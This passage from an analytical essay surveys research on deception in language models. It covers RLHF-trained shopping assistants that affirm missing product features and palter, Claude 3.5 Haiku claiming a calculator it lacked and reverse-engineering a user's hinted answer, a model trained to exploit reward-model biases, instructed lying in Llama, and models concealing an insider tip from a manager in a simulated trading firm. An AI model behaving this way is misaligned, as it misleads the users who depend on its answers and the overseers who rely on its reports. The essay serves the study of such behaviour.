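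Because each conversation came in matched versions, the percentages also allow a rough version of Stokke and Fallis's test, with the product information in place of a belief. After RLHF, the model affirmed the feature 97.8% of the time when the product had it and 67.9% of the time when it didn't. These figures add up to 165.7%, so in at least 65.7% of cases the model would have made the same claim whether it was true or false. Before RLHF, this share was at most 11.8%. Still, the trained model was about 30 percentage points less likely to affirm a feature the product lacked than one it had, so its indifference was far from complete.

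In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, and the assistant had no information about the screens of two of the three televisions. Before RLHF, it told the customer that it lacked this information. After RLHF, it replied that these two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are selling points of OLED screens. It did not quite say that either television had an OLED screen.

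RLHF also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. An investment adviser palters if she says that a fund has had strong returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shopping conversations, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague qualifiers such as "may help" by 26.8%. The estimated harm of paltering to users' decisions also nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the harm of unverified claims hardly changed. Yet more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

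The researchers found smaller increases, of about 4% to 10%, on a set of political questions and on BullshitEval, their own collection of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. Another language model labelled the responses and matched the majority verdict of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the humans barely agreed with one another, so these figures are less reliable than those about product features.

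The Bullshit Index can't detect paltering, because an adviser who palters affirms only what she believes. Paltering may depend on the truth more than ordinary bullshitting does, since she has to know which facts to leave out. A model might palter more simply, by learning to mention strengths and skip weaknesses. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) can count such cases because they measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation. They report deception in about 26% of turns even when a model's instructions seemed harmless, and an average of 43% for models trained with RLHF. But this measure can't show what the speaker knew, because an ignorant speaker can leave a listener just as wrong as a liar can.

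*Machine Bullshit* assumes that a model's multiple-choice answer expresses what it believes. But that answer is also output, and RLHF could have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions differently from how it talks to customers. The assumption is also weakest for small models like these two, if the findings of *The MASK Benchmark* and Smolin about capability are right. The table above doesn't rely on this assumption, because the assistant was given the product information and its claims came to depend less on that information, whatever it believed.

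### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

To find out directly whether information shapes an answer, researchers have to look at the computation that produces the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model out of millions of "features", which each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They traced how these features affected one another, and checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

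For example, when the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using information about which state Dallas is in to produce its answer.

The researchers then gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, which involved the cosine of 23,423. The model gave an answer and claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one. They found no sign that the model had calculated the answer, and they call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. For comparison, they had the model find the square root of 0.64, and they could see it working out the square root of 64.

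In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to find the cosine and multiply it by five, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by five made it less likely to say 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one, but it kept to the right answer when they did this with the square root.

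The model had no apparent information about the cosine in either case, but it used different information to fill the gap. With the imaginary calculator, as far as anyone could see, it just guessed and went on from there. With the hint, it started from what the user already believed and used correct arithmetic to produce working that would lead to it. That is much closer to audience management, and it fits the idea that a bullshitter needs true information about his listener more than about his topic. (If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the user's hint happened to lead the model fairly close to the truth.)

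One could defend the model's use of the hint, because someone who says he has done a sum by hand has offered some evidence about the answer. But a sensible person who accepted his answer wouldn't present it as the result of her own calculation. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't see why the model paid attention to the hint, because their method doesn't trace how a model directs its attention. Their suggestion that features for sycophancy might be involved is a guess.

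A model that gives a false account of how it reached an answer isn't always bullshitting about the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its computation estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one. It had calculated the right answer but seems to have had no access to how it did so. The evidence of bullshitting in the cosine case is therefore the apparent absence of any calculation, though Lindsey and colleagues warn that there may have been one they couldn't see. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

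They also found evidence that the model plans ahead. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. These features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a different target word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. This undermines the argument that a system which produces one word at a time can't choose its words for the sake of a later result, although planning a rhyme is different from planning an effect on an audience.

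A model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained for a different study comes closer to planning for an audience. It had learned from fictional documents that reward models have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases, and it began to exploit others too. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of the chatbot conversations they tried, but in only one when they gave the model the same requests without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The model therefore had an internal representation of what reward models score highly, and this representation affected what it wrote. Its trainers had deliberately given it this aim, so the case shows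 that a language model can work this way but doesn't show that ordinary chatbots do.

### Lies, errors and coin flips

A false answer can come from not knowing the truth or from avoiding it. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate the two by asking a model the same questions with and without a reason to lie. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had no reason to lie, and as a lie if the model knows the right answer and either was told to lie or had some other aim that lying would serve.

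The researchers mostly tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they told it to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers produced candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne before it began its answer. They then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. On questions that the model normally got right and could also lie about almost perfectly, this reduced its false answers to roughly the level of its ordinary mistakes. Asked for an untruthful answer about Jeff Bezos, for example, the model described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads switched off, it named him as the founder of Amazon.

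The model must already have had the right answers, since switching off parts of a network can't add knowledge such as who founded Amazon. This is good evidence of a process that steers away from a known truth, which is necessary for lying but not for bullshitting. But a user who asks for a lie isn't deceived by getting one, so these lies are unlike fraud.

Lies that nobody asked for are harder to identify. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, give the example of a model that correctly names Intel as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD when the user mentions being a loyal AMD customer. They contrast this with a model that always names AMD, which is mistaken, and one whose answers vary at random, which is guessing. They gave 16 models logic puzzles about which people could contact one another, and looked for errors that leaned in one direction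 and for cases where a model failed a hard question but answered an easier part of it correctly. For most models, both became more common as the puzzles got harder, which Wu and colleagues interpret as deception.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that limited ability could explain these errors. A student who can do one step of a long proof but gets the conclusion wrong isn't usually lying. Shkolnikov also doubts that a model's answer to an easier question, asked later, reveals what it believed earlier. In one experiment, two open models were asked to choose a number from one to ten secretly and replied only that they were done. When asked for the number, they gave answers spread across the range because they had never settled on one. When the researcher put a secret number in the prompt, the models gave that number a probability of about 99.9%.

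Shkolnikov's main argument starts from a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it states that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it states that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine trades illegally and conceals it. The coins are independent, and nothing selects the false report because it misleads, though anyone who saw only those cases would think the machine was deceiving people. Over many runs, its reports would not correlate with its trades, so if we counted its record of the trade as a belief, it would score 1, the maximum, on the Bullshit Index. The index therefore can't distinguish a speaker who puts something else ahead of the truth from a device that has no goals.

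A program usually picks each token of a language model's output at random according to the model's probabilities, so a false answer can appear even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov showed the two models records such as an equipment log, asked about them and measured which answer each model assigned the higher probability before the program picked one. The settings allowed the program to pick the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for one model and in only 31 for the other. In those cases, it picked the false answer about one time in five.

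Other results in the same study do suggest that the audience matters. In a simulated trading firm, an AI trader has acted on a confidential tip and has to report to its manager, Amy. Both models were more inclined to conceal the tip when Amy didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 13 for Alibaba's Qwen. The same amount of money was at stake either way, so the models were responding to what Amy knew. But the effect depended heavily on how she worded her question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with one wording, and 8 and 1 with another.

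The dishonest car dealer uses the same kind of information to reach a goal, but it is less clear that the models did. When Shkolnikov told them that the trader's aim was to maximise returns, they concealed more, even when concealment would *lose* money, though the increase was smaller in that case. Telling them to use concealment as a tactic had a much larger effect than giving them an aim and circumstances that made concealment useful. The difference was 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models may have been imitating dishonest traders in stories, without working out what would be profitable.

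Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown that a deceptive objective is a model's own, because the prompt or the training data could always have supplied it. This standard is very strict, since people can also pursue aims that others gave them, as the junior lawyer does.

### Ignorance, lying and two kinds of bullshitting

We can sort most of these cases by what the model knew about the topic and how this affected its answer. We can call bullshitting *informed* if the speaker has the relevant information but the answer doesn't depend on it, and *uninformed* if the speaker lacks the information and answers anyway. These labels describe how an answer came about, but whether giving it counts as bullshitting in Frankfurt's full sense still depends on whether the model has a goal.

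| Case | Information about the topic | How it affects the answer | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model always names AMD as the maker of the first microprocessor | Wrong | The answer follows it | Ignorance |
| A model told to lie avoids the capital of Australia | Right | The answer steers away from it | Lying |
| After RLHF, a model affirms a feature the product lacks | Right | Much less than before RLHF | Informed bullshitting, often with lying |
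| After RLHF, a model affirms a feature it has no information about | None | None | Uninformed bullshitting |
| A model claims to have used a calculator | None found | None found | Uninformed bullshitting |
| A model works back from the user's answer | None found | The answer follows the user's belief | Uninformed about the topic, informed about the listener |

Informed and uninformed bullshitting may need different remedies. A real calculator might have stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from inventing a cosine. But the shopping assistant had a fact sheet and still gave wrong answers about two-thirds of the time when the sheet showed that the feature was missing. It needed a reason to report what was on the sheet, because its training had rewarded it for satisfying the customer.

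None of the cases in the table shows a model caring about the truth. The model that lied about Australia used the right answer only to avoid it. The honest square root is weak evidence, because the user also wanted a correct answer. Better evidence would have to come from cases where the model has something to lose by answering truthfully, and the shopping conversations come closest. When the truth would disappoint the customer, Llama-3-8b said that the cheapest product lacked the feature 61.9% of the time before RLHF and 25.8% afterwards. If the model cared about the truth for its own sake, that rate should have fallen less, although the remaining truthful answers could reflect some concern for accuracy or just habits that the training hadn't yet removed.
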